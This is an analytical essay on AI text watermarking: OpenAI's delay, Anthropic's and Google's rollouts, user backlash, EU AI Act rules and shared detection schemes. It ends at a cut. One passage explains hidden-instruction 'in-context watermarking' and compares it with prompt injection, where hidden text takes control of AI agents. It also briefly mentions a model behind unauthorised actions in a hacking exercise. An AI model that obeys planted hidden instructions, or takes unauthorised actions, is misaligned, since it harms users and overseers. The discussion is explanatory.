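Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum reported OpenAI's survey results in the Wall Street Journal in August 2024. According to the passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, OpenAI's staff had debated the watermark for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper. According to a longer extract on the news site OODAloop, employees were torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

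OpenAI had also surveyed people worldwide in April 2023, and they supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But 69 per cent of ChatGPT users believed such a tool would lead to false accusations. The payoff table would predict this difference, since most of the public would benefit from checking other people's text, while ChatGPT users would have their own text checked.

Aaronson, who was at OpenAI during much of the debate, says its leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and move to a model without one. He hoped California would solve the problem by requiring every company to mark its output, but the state required this only for audiovisual content.

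In a statement the day the article appeared, OpenAI gave two other reasons. It said the watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes, but people could easily defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or using a variant of Aaronson's pineapple trick. OpenAI also feared a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a language that is not their own.

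### How well the reasons have held up

OpenAI was right that people could get round the watermark, and they still can. But textGrain has much the same weakness, so OpenAI evidently still saw some point in a watermark once the law required one.

Willison (2024) argued that a determined cheat could choose another company's model, which made watermarking "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage". These two claims are in tension, because if the mark is easy to remove, a customer who dislikes it can remove it and stay. The customers most likely to leave may be people who would never bother to disguise their text but worry about how a client or employer would react if it were flagged.

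The fear of false accusations was reasonable, because a detector can have a much higher error rate than its operator advertises. But withholding the watermark did not protect people from accusations, since teachers and clients used post-hoc detectors or their own judgement instead. In August 2024, a commenter on Language Log pointed to a freelance writer who had described being falsely accused of using ChatGPT. Aaronson now refers colleagues who want to catch cheating students to Pangram, mainly because they have no usable watermark detector.

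OpenAI's concern about non-native speakers has held up best, because people who need more help with their English will have more marked text to be judged on. The reason usually given is that early post-hoc detectors were biased, but Nemecek and colleagues note that this bias does not carry over directly to watermarks. Another Language Log commenter described a science professor, fluent in English but not a native speaker, who saves a lot of time by having ChatGPT draft routine emails for him to edit. A correct flag on those emails could still harm him if readers thought less of him for it. No provider has published detection results for different groups of users, so the size of the effect is unknown.

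### Why Google could go ahead

Google announced in May 2024 that it would watermark Gemini's text, and it has not visibly lost users since. This could mean that OpenAI's fears were exaggerated, but Google's watermark gave people less reason to leave than OpenAI's might have.

According to Aaronson, Google heavily restricted who could use the detector for Gemini's watermark, so his academic colleagues could not use it to check essays. Because teachers could not detect the watermark, students had little reason to abandon Gemini over it. The restriction therefore reduced the commercial risk of watermarking, but it also reduced the public benefit.

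Google also watermarked only part of its output at first. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mentions only the Gemini website and mobile app. If those were the only places, developers who built products on Gemini could still get unmarked text. They were also the customers most likely to have clients of their own to worry about.

Google's comparison of 20 million responses also does not show whether watermarking would drive customers away. Users rated the quality of answers, not whether they would stay with a service whose text other people could identify. A small loss of customers could also have gone unnoticed while Gemini was growing for other reasons.

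### What happened when Anthropic went ahead

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 was a better test of OpenAI's fear, because Anthropic told customers about the watermark and promised a detector anyone could use while ChatGPT's text was still unmarked. OpenAI had said it would follow, however.

Within a week, Business Insider found dozens of people on X who said they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions because of the watermark. Anthropic told the publication that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) concluded that there was no evidence yet of a material loss of subscribers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* noted that several of the people who left also cited a newspaper article about the past business practices of the chief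 executive's wife.

This is good evidence against customers leaving suddenly, but weaker evidence about the drop in use that OpenAI's survey predicted. The survey asked whether people would use ChatGPT less, which they can do without cancelling, and Anthropic has not published usage figures. Its statement covered only the first few days, when it had not yet added the watermark to its older models. There was also no public detector, so nobody had lost a client or failed a course because of the watermark. Customers could still leave gradually once that starts to happen.

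*Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60 per cent in a week. Gizmodo reported that the best-known removal program, by the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer, had passed 15,000 endorsements on GitHub. Meyer said the first version took him about five hours to build.

These figures show that the watermark was unpopular, but they are weak evidence of lost business. Endorsing a program on GitHub takes one click, and someone who wants to remove Claude's watermark is presumably still using Claude. Easy removal may even have helped Anthropic keep customers who would otherwise have left.

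### Why people were angry

Mowshowitz thinks the main cause of the protest was hostility towards Anthropic. His best evidence is that Google had used the same kind of watermark for two years without a similar protest. He also blames the word "watermark", which makes people think of ugly patterns across stock photographs, and a widespread belief that the mark must make the writing worse. He adds that some people do not want others to know they used AI.

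Anthropic had promised a public detector, which weakens the comparison with Google. Mowshowitz describes Google's detector as public too, but Aaronson's colleagues could not get the access they wanted. Many of Claude's customers also use it for paid work, and could lose money if their text were flagged. They had reason to worry more than Gemini's users, even if they had nothing against Anthropic.

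凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's interviews, reports several customers' objections to Anthropic's watermark. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a Czech freelance developer, used Claude to translate text and review code. He feared that a mark in the code he delivered could raise questions about who had written it, or trigger penalties under his contracts. He said the watermark had prompted him to look at Chinese AI services. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, worried that text he had written himself would carry the mark after Claude translated it or corrected the spelling. He was moving his programming to Cursor and Grok.

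Mowshowitz could reply that a client especially deserves to know about AI use when the contract penalizes it. That is fair if the client has banned all use of AI. If the client has banned only AI-written code, a developer who asked Claude to check his own work has kept to the contract, but might struggle to prove it if a detector flags his code. Meyer similarly objects that a watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing", though he supports telling readers where content came from.

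Other critics raised objections of principle, which better detection would not answer. One critic Mowshowitz quotes compared the watermark to the copy protection on films and games, because it changes a product she pays for without serving her. She said that even harmless changes of this kind would push her towards open models. Santiago Rivera Martínez, who runs a digital agency, cancelled because the episode reminded him how much his work depended on a company that could change its terms at any time.

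*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) suggests reducing the resistance by using watermarks to measure how AI text spreads, without identifying who used it. Employees would have less reason to object if they did not fear surveillance. This would address most of the complaints from Claude's customers, who worried about what a client or employer might find. However, teachers could then no longer use watermarks to identify students who used AI, which is the use they care about most.

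### Letting the teacher add the mark

Liu and colleagues conclude that providers will adopt watermarks widely only where the people involved have their own reasons to want them. They list four obstacles to marking all of a model's text: losing customers to rivals that don't mark theirs, disputes over who controls the detector, easy removal, and unfairness to people who did much of the work themselves. The version they published in July 2026 no longer lists easy removal among the main barriers.

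These obstacles largely disappear in some uses. A developer that filters its own models' output from training data can keep the detector to itself. A corporate customer might want a hidden mark in AI summaries of its confidential documents so that it could trace a leak, and a provider could attract business by offering one.

Liu and colleagues propose in-context watermarking for schools and academic conferences, in which a teacher or organiser hides an instruction in a document. A teacher could add a line of white text to an assignment that tells any AI model to favour words beginning with certain letters. A student who pastes the whole assignment into a chatbot would get an answer with an unusually high number of those words.

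Suppose half of the words in ordinary English begin with the chosen letters. A 200-word answer would then contain about 100 such words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the instruction raised the number to 130, the count would be more than four standard deviations above normal. The teacher would know which letters to count, so they would not need a detector from the provider. Liu and colleagues report that this works well on leading models and improves as models get better at following instructions.

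The method catches only students who paste in the document without noticing the hidden instruction. It misses anyone who types out the question. A blind student's screen reader might also read the instruction aloud, and an honest student could follow it by mistake.

The method also conflicts with security. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and emails to take control of AI agents, so developers train their models to ignore such instructions. Liu and colleagues expect providers to support the method because providers already want models that follow instructions well. But a model that reliably ignores an attacker's hidden text may also ignore the teacher's.

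One suggestion is that providers could agree on a special pattern for such documents, like the one on banknotes that photocopiers recognise. This would bring back the problem the method was meant to avoid, because a provider that ignored the pattern would draw students who wanted to cheat away from the providers that respected it.

Liu and colleagues argue that legislation is slow, differs between countries and cannot produce widespread adoption alone, though they do not oppose legal mandates. The law has since had more effect on the largest providers than Liu and colleagues expected. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced text watermarks within three months of the European rules taking effect.

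## What the law requires and what each provider now does

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, does not mention watermarks. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, notes that the Act's preamble lists several possible techniques, including watermarks, metadata and logs of what a system has produced. In principle, a provider could try to comply by keeping a database of past answers, like the one Aaronson rejected.

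"Machine-readable" means that software must be able to read the mark, even if a person reading the text cannot. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". For example, someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

Article 50(4) requires businesses and other professional users to put a visible label on AI text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics or health. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. CEPA's article on watermarking confuses this rule with the provider's duty to mark text, describing human review as the only exception to marking. An editor's approval can remove the need for a label, but the provider must still mark the text when its system generates it.

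### Who has to mark text

A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the provider can be based anywhere. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it.

This definition covers many companies that have never trained a model. A Spanish firm that sells a tutoring chatbot under its own brand is a provider, even if the chatbot runs on OpenAI's model. The firm cannot add a watermark unless it controls the software that selects the tokens. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore expects many such companies to need help from the model's developer, according to its blog, WSGR Data Advisor.

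The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* cites a legal commentary that reads this as a duty to adopt the best solution reasonably available, with no guarantee of success. So OpenAI is not in breach merely because textGrain loses most of its detections after someone changes a quarter of the words. But the standard should rise as the technology improves. If a semantic watermark became cheap and reliable, a provider would find it harder to defend a mark that paraphrasing removes.

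### What the law leaves out

The Act exempts systems to the extent that they help with standard editing or do not substantially change the material a user gives them. It also exempts some law enforcement uses. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2026 treat spellchecking, grammar correction and formatting as standard editing. Translations, summaries and rewriting that changes a text's style or structure need a mark.

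The guidelines also exclude source code, short strings of numbers or symbols, and output that only other machines will process. A narrow exemption covers some industrial and business-to-business uses.

These exemptions allow but do not require a provider to leave out the mark. To use them, a provider would need a separate way to tell whether a request was for proofreading or rewriting. Anthropic instead applies its watermark to all text from supported models.

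Article 50(2) does not require providers to mark code either. Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, reports that OpenAI's European watermark will cover both, and Anthropic's covers its programming tool, Claude Code. Vladislav Rajtmajer, the Czech developer, feared that a mark in his code could cause trouble with clients, but the law does not require that mark. Arturo Villarroya objected to marks on text that Claude had translated or spellchecked, and of these the law requires marks only on the translations.

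### Deadlines and fines

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave providers of systems already on the EU market until 2 December to meet the marking duty. Providers do not have to mark text that their systems produced before August.

The extra time applied to systems already on the market, and a chatbot can remain on the market for years while its developer replaces the model inside it. If ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, counted as such systems, OpenAI could wait until 5 October to announce a text watermark without breaking the law.

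*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the model and the system, as with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The transition ended on 2 December, so regulators have had only a few days to act against a large provider whose older systems still lack a mark.

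### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) leaves companies to work out what an adequate mark for text would be, and the Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 gives them an answer. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), six independent experts appointed by the AI Office, led the drafting. More than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part.

The Code concludes that no single technique is reliable enough for most content. Signatories must therefore put both a signed metadata record and an invisible watermark in a picture, a video or a document such as a PDF. Text in a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so the Code requires only the watermark. Keeping logs or fingerprints (condensed digital descriptions of past output) is optional.

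The Code exempts passages under 200 tokens from watermarking. Longer passages must carry a watermark, even if it will be less reliable than one in an image. OpenAI's results show why short passages are exempt, since its detector missed about one in five psychology passages of exactly 200 tokens.

The threshold exempts most of the fake reviews and political comments that a platform might want to check. A platform could still pool many short comments from one account if they all carry the mark, as they usually will when the provider marks everything. Anthropic does this. Marking everything is also the simplest approach, because the software has to draw the first token before it knows how long the answer will be. A provider that found a way to leave short answers unmarked would comply with the Code but make pooling useless.

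Signatories must also generally keep their marks detectable after common changes, including paraphrasing, and after deliberate attempts at removal. But Orrick notes that this measure does not apply to systems that need only one layer of marking. A chatbot that produces only free-form text would seem to be exempt, even though marks in such text are the easiest to remove. The Act itself still requires those marks to be robust, as far as is feasible.

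Signatories must also offer a free detector, though for now they may restrict its use on chat text to vetted users. They must make their detection interoperable by 2 February 2027.

The European Commission says on its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page that the Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act. However, a company that complies in some other way must prove that its measures are adequate, and the Commission warns that each national authority will make its own assessment. WSGR Data Advisor describes signatories as enjoying a presumption of compliance, while Orrick cautions that signing is not conclusive evidence. Both can be right, because a regulator could still find that a signatory had not done what it promised.

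### Who signed

By 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 in July, and 103 of them had signed the section on marking. The others had signed only the section on visible labels.

The total is a poor guide to how much AI text carries a watermark, because the 103 include Lufthansa, Getty Images and Barcelona's provincial council, as well as firms that sell marking and detection tools. More importantly, they also include Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Amazon, Apple, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

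A company that has not signed must still obey Article 50(2) if it offers a system in the EU. The text it supplies may also carry another company's watermark. For example, Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service AWS, and Anthropic watermarks the text Claude generates there.

### What each provider does

A dash in the table means that we can't infer that detail from a company's decision on whether to sign. The company may still mark its text.

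| Provider | Signed the marking section | Text watermark | Where it applies | Default or opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | SynthID-Text | Gemini's website and app, since before the EU rule | Default |
| Anthropic | Yes | A version of SynthID-Text | All Claude products and cloud partners, worldwide | Default |
| OpenAI | Yes | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; API worldwide | Default in the EU products; opt-in for the API |
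| Mistral | Yes | Its own method | Text generated on its own servers | — |
| Meta | Yes | Has published TextSeal and TextSeal2 | — | — |
| Microsoft | Yes | Anthropic's, on Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Claude in Foundry, worldwide | Default for Claude |
| xAI | No | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No | — | — | — |

Anthropic has gone furthest. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it in August as one of the first large developers to explain in practical terms how it would comply. At that point it had promised only to work on marking its older models. It now lists 19 models with a text watermark, many of them released before August. One is Claude Mythos 5, the model behind most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's hacking exercise. If an agent running on Mythos 5 did the same today, its messages would be watermarked.

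OpenAI calls its approach "phased". Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that the watermark covers "eligible" output from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and that API customers, who build OpenAI's models into their own products, can turn it on anywhere in the world.

According to Rijo, the API option was available immediately in October, and the European products were to follow within weeks. In a company column updated on 6 November, Timewell (2026) still described the European launch as under way. Timewell also suggested that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had been slower than others to mark text, but the column is a weak source for what xAI does now.

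### Why Anthropic marks everywhere and OpenAI does not

In August, the Australian technology publication Information Age reported that both companies were likely to apply their new marking worldwide. OpenAI later chose to mark by default only where the law required it.

The size of the fine helps to explain that choice. In the two-provider example, a fine of 15 on a business worth 100 made both providers mark their text. For a large company, the real maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would be 3. Suppose a provider does a fifth of its business in the EU, and loses a tenth of its business in any market where it adds a watermark and its rivals do not. It would lose 10 by marking everywhere and 2 by marking only in the EU, so it would do better to pay the fine of 3 than to mark everywhere, but best to mark only in the EU.

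The European loss should be smaller still, because the provider's rivals there also have to mark their text. A regulator can also order a company to correct a breach, so paying the fine and continuing the breach is less attractive than it appears from these figures. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would have good reason to mark only European text.

The opt-in for the API also fits the way the law assigns responsibility, because it lets each customer decide whether to use the mark. The Spanish tutoring firm is the provider of its chatbot, so it must mark the chatbot's text. A firm that uses the same model to write product descriptions for shops in Texas probably does not have to. However, a small European developer may not know the duty exists, or may assume OpenAI has already met it.

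Anthropic signed the Code as a provider of both models and systems. It adds the watermark at the model level, so developers who build on Claude get marked text without doing anything. Anthropic still tells them to work out for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products, because a watermark alone may not meet all of its requirements.

United Nations University suggests that Anthropic marks text worldwide because running one version of Claude is simpler and cheaper than running two. This inference is plausible, particularly since Anthropic also sells access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft and would have to arrange a regional version with each of them. However, OpenAI evidently considers a regional version worth the effort.

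A provider that watermarks all its text worldwide also does not have to find out where that text will end up. United Nations University argues that nothing in the Act compels Anthropic to mark an answer for a user in Singapore, which is probably right if the answer stays there. But the Act can apply when people use a system's output in the EU, so it could cover a London advertising agency that uses a chatbot to write copy for customers in Germany. A provider that uses the user's location to decide whether to mark a text could miss such cases.

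### Rules in other countries

No other law that CEPA's article describes has had a comparable effect on text from the large American providers. California's AI Transparency Act requires them to offer detection tools and to embed a record of origin in AI-generated images, video and audio, but it leaves out text, an omission that disappointed Aaronson. Congress has considered bills on the subject, but no federal law requires watermarking.

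China requires both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content, including text. The hidden label can be metadata, which is lost when someone copies the text, rather than a pattern in the choice of words. South Korea requires clear labels on deepfakes but lets companies choose among watermarks, pop-ups and notices for other AI content.

In July 2023, before any of these rules applied to them, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. One was to develop ways of showing users that content was AI-generated, such as watermarks, but the detailed wording covered only audio and visual content.

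OpenAI began adding provenance metadata to its images in 2024 and later added Google's SynthID watermark. In *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI welcomed the Code in June 2026 but listed marking methods only for images, although it had had a text watermark ready for about three years. The voluntary commitments and the Californian law both left text out, and OpenAI did not mark its text until a law included it.

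### How much a regional rule achieved

Supporters of the European rule can point to how quickly providers acted. In August 2026, Goedecke knew of only one provider, Google, that had said it watermarked text. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral had all described watermarks of their own. Anthropic presented its watermark as a way to keep its commitments under the Code, and OpenAI presented its own as a response to the Act. The two companies probably would not both have acted so soon without the law.

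Inside the EU, the rule has removed much of the reason for providers not to watermark. A customer who dislikes Claude's watermark gains little by moving to ChatGPT, because OpenAI has committed to marking its text too. The customer could still turn to open-weight models or to a provider that ignores the law, and the number of such providers will depend on enforcement.

Outside the EU, a provider that marks its text can still lose users to one that does not, as in the earlier example. A student in Ohio who wants unmarked text can switch from Claude to ChatGPT and does not have to reword anything. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide by choice, and if it began to lose American customers, it could limit the watermark to Europe without breaking any European law.

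One complaint is that Brussels is setting the terms for everyone. Regulators call it the Brussels Effect when a company follows one market's rules everywhere because that is easier than running separate versions of a product. Claude's users in Brazil or India now get a watermark because of a law that their own representatives had no part in. The watermark is a hidden pattern in the words, the form that Europe's Code favours, though other countries might have preferred a visible notice or nothing at all.

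But OpenAI's decision shows that the law left providers a choice, so these users have at least as much reason to complain to Anthropic as to the EU. Their governments can also write their own rules, as China did. A country that objected to hidden marks could forbid them, and Anthropic would then have to build a regional version of Claude, which it has not done so far.

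## What a common scheme would share

The European rule required the largest providers to mark their text but left each to do it separately. A common scheme would make text easier to check, but some kinds of sharing would create risks that separate schemes don't have.

### A shared duty

Today a teacher with a suspicious essay has to try each company's detector, if she can get access. The companies may set different thresholds and word their answers differently. If three detectors find nothing and the fourth returns "uncertain", she has to work out for herself what that means. Nobody calculates the combined chance of a false flag across all the detectors, because each company knows only its own error rate.

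Separate schemes limit a failure to one provider, so someone who steals OpenAI's key learns nothing about Claude's watermark. They also let a company that invents a better method adopt it without asking its rivals.

The Code of Practice, drafted by Bontcheva and colleagues, makes the providers' separate detectors slightly easier to use. Signatories must publish how to access their detectors and build them into other software, and the Code encourages them to list the detectors in public registries. A university or software company could use that information to build a single page where teachers can check text with the signatories' detectors.

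### A shared method

Google has released SynthID-Text as open-source software, so any developer can use the method with its own key, as Anthropic did. The teacher would still need every company's detector, but small providers get a tested watermark without a research team. Outsiders can also learn something about several companies' watermarks from one public version, as Nemecek and colleagues did.

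A common scheme risks letting one flaw affect every provider at once. In tests by Dao and colleagues, about a tenth of the keys for Aaronson's method were bad on ordinary web pages, so ten providers with different keys could expect about one bad key between them. Separate keys gave no such protection with the trained detector for SynthID-Text, because almost no key was bad on about half of the collections and every key was bad on nearly all the rest.

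Agreement between two such detectors could also mislead people. The trained detector wrongly flagged about a third of Python files. If two providers each used it and their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag roughly one Python file in nine. A programmer's employer might take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

Providers could fix that flaw without changing the watermark, since the simple average works on the same marked text. A flaw in how the software places the mark would be harder to deal with. Nobody can re-mark text already in circulation, and a technique for removing or forging one provider's mark would probably work on the other providers' marks.

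A compulsory common method would also slow improvement, because a provider with a better idea would have to persuade all its rivals to switch. OpenAI and Mistral both announced new methods in the last three months of 2026, and Dao and colleagues describe a system in which AI agents propose new watermarks for software to check and score. The Code avoids this problem by letting signatories choose their own watermark. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still finds text the company marked earlier.

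### A shared detection service

Puccetti proposes a "Centralized Verifier", a single page where the teacher could submit the essay. A trusted authority would run it, and providers would join voluntarily. The verifier would first check for signed metadata. If it found none, or the signature was not genuine, it would send the text to every participating provider's detector.

Participants in a workshop for the study thought a single standard might demand too much of providers. Puccetti therefore also describes a decentralised version, in which an authority approves several organisations to run such services. Each organisation could set its own technical requirements but might cover only some of the providers, so the teacher might again have to try several pages.

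Either version sends a student's essay to perhaps ten companies instead of one. The Code requires signatories to delete submitted text immediately after checking it. It also encourages them to ask for a processed version that doesn't reveal its content, but a token watermark makes this difficult because the detector needs the words in their original order.

The service would also wrongly flag more human texts than any single detector. If ten independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a human-written essay's chance of passing all of them is 0.99^10, or 90.4 per cent, so the service would wrongly flag about 9.6 per cent of human texts. To keep the total at 1 per cent, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent.

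That stricter limit makes watermarked text harder to detect. The last column of the table uses Aaronson's scoring on 1,000-token passages of predictable writing, where one token in five is an even choice between two words and the rest are certain.

| Keys tested | Human texts wrongly flagged at 1% per key | Rate per key that keeps the total at 1% | Marked passages found at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
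| 1 | 1% | 1% | 78% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% | 31% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% | 25% |

The loss is small where the model had plenty of choice. In 200-token passages with an even choice at every token, moving from one key to ten would raise the detection threshold from a score of about 234 to about 247. Marked passages score 300 on average, so the service would still find nearly all of them. Real text usually offers some choice, but less than this. OpenAI's detector found about 80 per cent of 200-token psychology passages at a 1 per cent false positive rate. A rough calculation suggests that at 0.1 per cent it would find between half and two thirds.

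There could be many more keys than providers, because companies that change their keys must keep the old ones. If five providers had ten keys each, the service would need to run 50 tests. It could run fewer by asking when the text was written and trying only the keys in use at that time. This would be easy for an essay set last month but harder for an anonymous web page.

The extra false flags matter most where marked text is rare. Phan and colleagues give the example of a platform that checks a million documents, 1,000 of them watermarked. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the watermarked documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would produce 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. Ten such detectors would still produce about 900 correct flags, but nearly 10,000 wrong ones.

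These figures assume that every detector's advertised error rate is accurate. If one provider's detector wrongly flagged a fifth of court opinions, the service would flag at least a fifth of them, however accurate the other nine detectors were. The service would need to test every detector on the same human writing before adding it.

To correct for using a single fixed key, Dao and colleagues require a false positive rate of one in 40,000. Extending this correction to ten keys, treated as one large key, lowers the required rate to one in 400,000 for each. At that rate, the service would still find about 97 per cent of marked text in 200-token passages with an even choice at every token. A trained detector would need at least 400,000 sample texts for each key to be set to so low a rate.

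### Finding the right detector first

The service could avoid most of these tests if the text showed which detector to use. One solution the Code accepts is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that directs people to the right provider. The signpost can go in the metadata of a picture or a PDF, but in plain text it would have to be another pattern in the words, which would use up some of the freedom in word choice that the main watermark needs.

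Anyone who can read a signpost can probably learn to remove or fake it. Neither would do much harm if people used the signpost only to decide which provider to ask. If it were missing, the service would have to ask every provider, as before, and a fake one would send the service to a provider that would find no watermark with its secret key.

*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) studies the same difficulty within a single company that gives each user a separate key. As the number of users grows, unmarked text becomes more likely to match somebody's key by chance. The paper proposes putting two watermarks in different tokens of the same text, one that shows only that the text is marked and another that identifies the user.

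Providers could adapt this by sharing one key for the general mark and keeping their own keys for the rest. In the 1,000-token example, giving half the tokens to the shared mark would let a detector find 44 per cent of marked passages at a 1 per cent false positive rate. That is slightly worse than testing ten separate keys on the whole text, but much better than testing a hundred. The split would therefore make sense only if many providers joined or if providers changed their keys often.

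### A shared key

In principle, a shared method and key would let the teacher run a single test, with no extra false positives from other companies' keys.

Companies divide text into tokens differently. One model may write "overcast" as a single token and another as "over" and "cast". A detector that divides the text differently from the model computes the wrong numbers. The detector might have to score a text once for each company's way of dividing it, which would bring back some of the problem that a shared key was meant to solve. Providers could agree on a common vocabulary of tokens, but a model learns its vocabulary in training, so they could not easily change it in existing models.

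The larger objection to sharing one key is security. If ten companies each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking the shared key in a given year, there is an 18 per cent chance that all ten watermarks fail together that year.

The companies could replace the key after a leak, but that would not make watermarks in older text reliable evidence again. An essay that a company marked before the leak would look the same as one that a forger marked with the old key afterward. Only detection results recorded before the leak would remain as reliable as before.

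A shared key would also make it harder for a platform investigating a propaganda campaign to know which company to ask. Even if the mark named the provider, anyone with the key could forge the name. A shared key is therefore convenient for the teacher but makes tracing harder for the people who most need to know where a text came from.

### Text that passes through two models

A shared key makes the watermark easier to detect when several models contribute to one text. Suppose Claude writes half of a 400-token essay and Gemini writes the other half, and at every second token the model has an even choice between two words. If both models used the same key, the essay would score about 500 under Aaronson's method. The threshold for a 1 per cent false positive rate is about 448, so the detector would almost always find the watermark.

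With separate keys, each detector scores the other model's half as if a person had written it. The average score falls to 450, and each company finds its mark only a little more than half the time. If the two detectors belonged to a ten-provider service that allowed each a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, each would find its mark in about a quarter of such essays, and at least one would do so in about two-fifths of them.

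The service could detect watermarks more reliably if the detectors returned scores instead of a yes or no, because two scores just below the threshold are stronger evidence together than either is alone. But precise scores would also help someone trying to evade detection see which edits weakened the mark.

If the second model only lightly edits the first one's text, both marks may remain. The service could then report that both models were involved, but not what each did. A strong Claude mark and a weak OpenAI mark could mean that ChatGPT corrected an essay by Claude, or that the student added a paragraph from ChatGPT.

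The Code requires signatories to try to preserve existing metadata when a user uploads marked content for their system to change, but it has no similar rule for text watermarks. To follow such a rule, ChatGPT would have to send every pasted paragraph to every rival's detector to check for a watermark, and it still could not rewrite the paragraph freely without destroying the original watermark.

A business that builds a product on another company's model might want to add its own watermark to the provider's. Puccetti warns that two kinds of marking can interfere when both affect the choice of tokens. They also draw on the same limited entropy. The Code lets such a business rely on its supplier's watermark. This is usually the better choice because a second watermark would weaken the first.

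### The Commission's study and work on standards

Puccetti's study for the European Commission defines interoperability as the ability of one provider's detector to recognise another provider's marks. It rates techniques on a five-step scale from "absent" to "full", and none reaches "full". Watermarks get the middle rating, "agreement based", because another company can detect them only if it knows the algorithm and has the secret key. Metadata and post-hoc detectors rate one step higher because they need no private information. Marks built into a model's weights rate one step lower than watermarks, as do logs.

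The middle rating applies to a company that runs a rival's detector itself. The Centralized Verifier would send the text to the company that already has the key, so no other company would need secret information. Text watermarks can therefore be much more interoperable in practice than the rating suggests, if the companies agree to answer each other's queries.

Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, found that researchers had hardly worked out what interoperability should mean for text watermarks and that no method met all four of the AI Act's requirements. Souverain recommends more research on watermarks built into the model. These might help with open-weight models, but they would be less interoperable on Puccetti's scale.

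In June 2026 the Code stated that signed metadata was the only kind of marking with relevant interoperability standards. For other marks, signatories have until February 2027 to do at least one of the following: give outside software a standard way to query their detectors, add signposts, join a shared detection service, or adopt a comparable solution. They must also adopt better standards as these emerge, where feasible and needed for their systems.

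The European Commission announced two task forces for signatories of the Code, and Timewell reports that they started work in September. The Code suggests that signatories develop common tests, reference collections of text and standard interfaces between detectors. Of these, an interface standard looks most useful now. It could specify how to submit a text, which dates the keys cover, and how to report the evidence and error rate. OpenAI could then keep textGrain, and a company with a semantic watermark could join without other companies changing their watermarks.

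### The example of images

Providers have already cooperated more closely on other media than on text. According to InfoQ (2026), they have converged on C2PA for images, audio and video. Anyone can check a C2PA signature without the signer's secret key, so one program can read records from many companies.

In May 2026 OpenAI also adopted Google's SynthID watermark for its images. This resembles a scheme in which providers share a method but keep separate identities. OpenAI says its checking tool looks for a SynthID watermark "that originates from OpenAI", so sharing the method does not stop it from telling its own images from Google's.

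OpenAI's adoption of Google's SynthID watermark did not produce a shared detector. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that OpenAI's measures covered only its own products. OpenAI lists images, audio files and PDFs, but not plain text, as formats its public checker supports.

Text is harder to mark than pictures, partly because copying it leaves the metadata behind and partly because it has far less room for a hidden pattern. An image 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high has three million colour values, and software can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing. A short answer may have only 200 tokens, many of which allow no choice. Srinivasan observes that there are usually more ways to respond to a request with a picture than with text.

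Software can add a watermark to a finished picture, whichever model made it, but the main text watermarks work while the model chooses each token, so every provider must build them into its own system. OpenAI could therefore adopt Google's image watermark and still have good reasons to develop its own for text.

### Agreements between rivals

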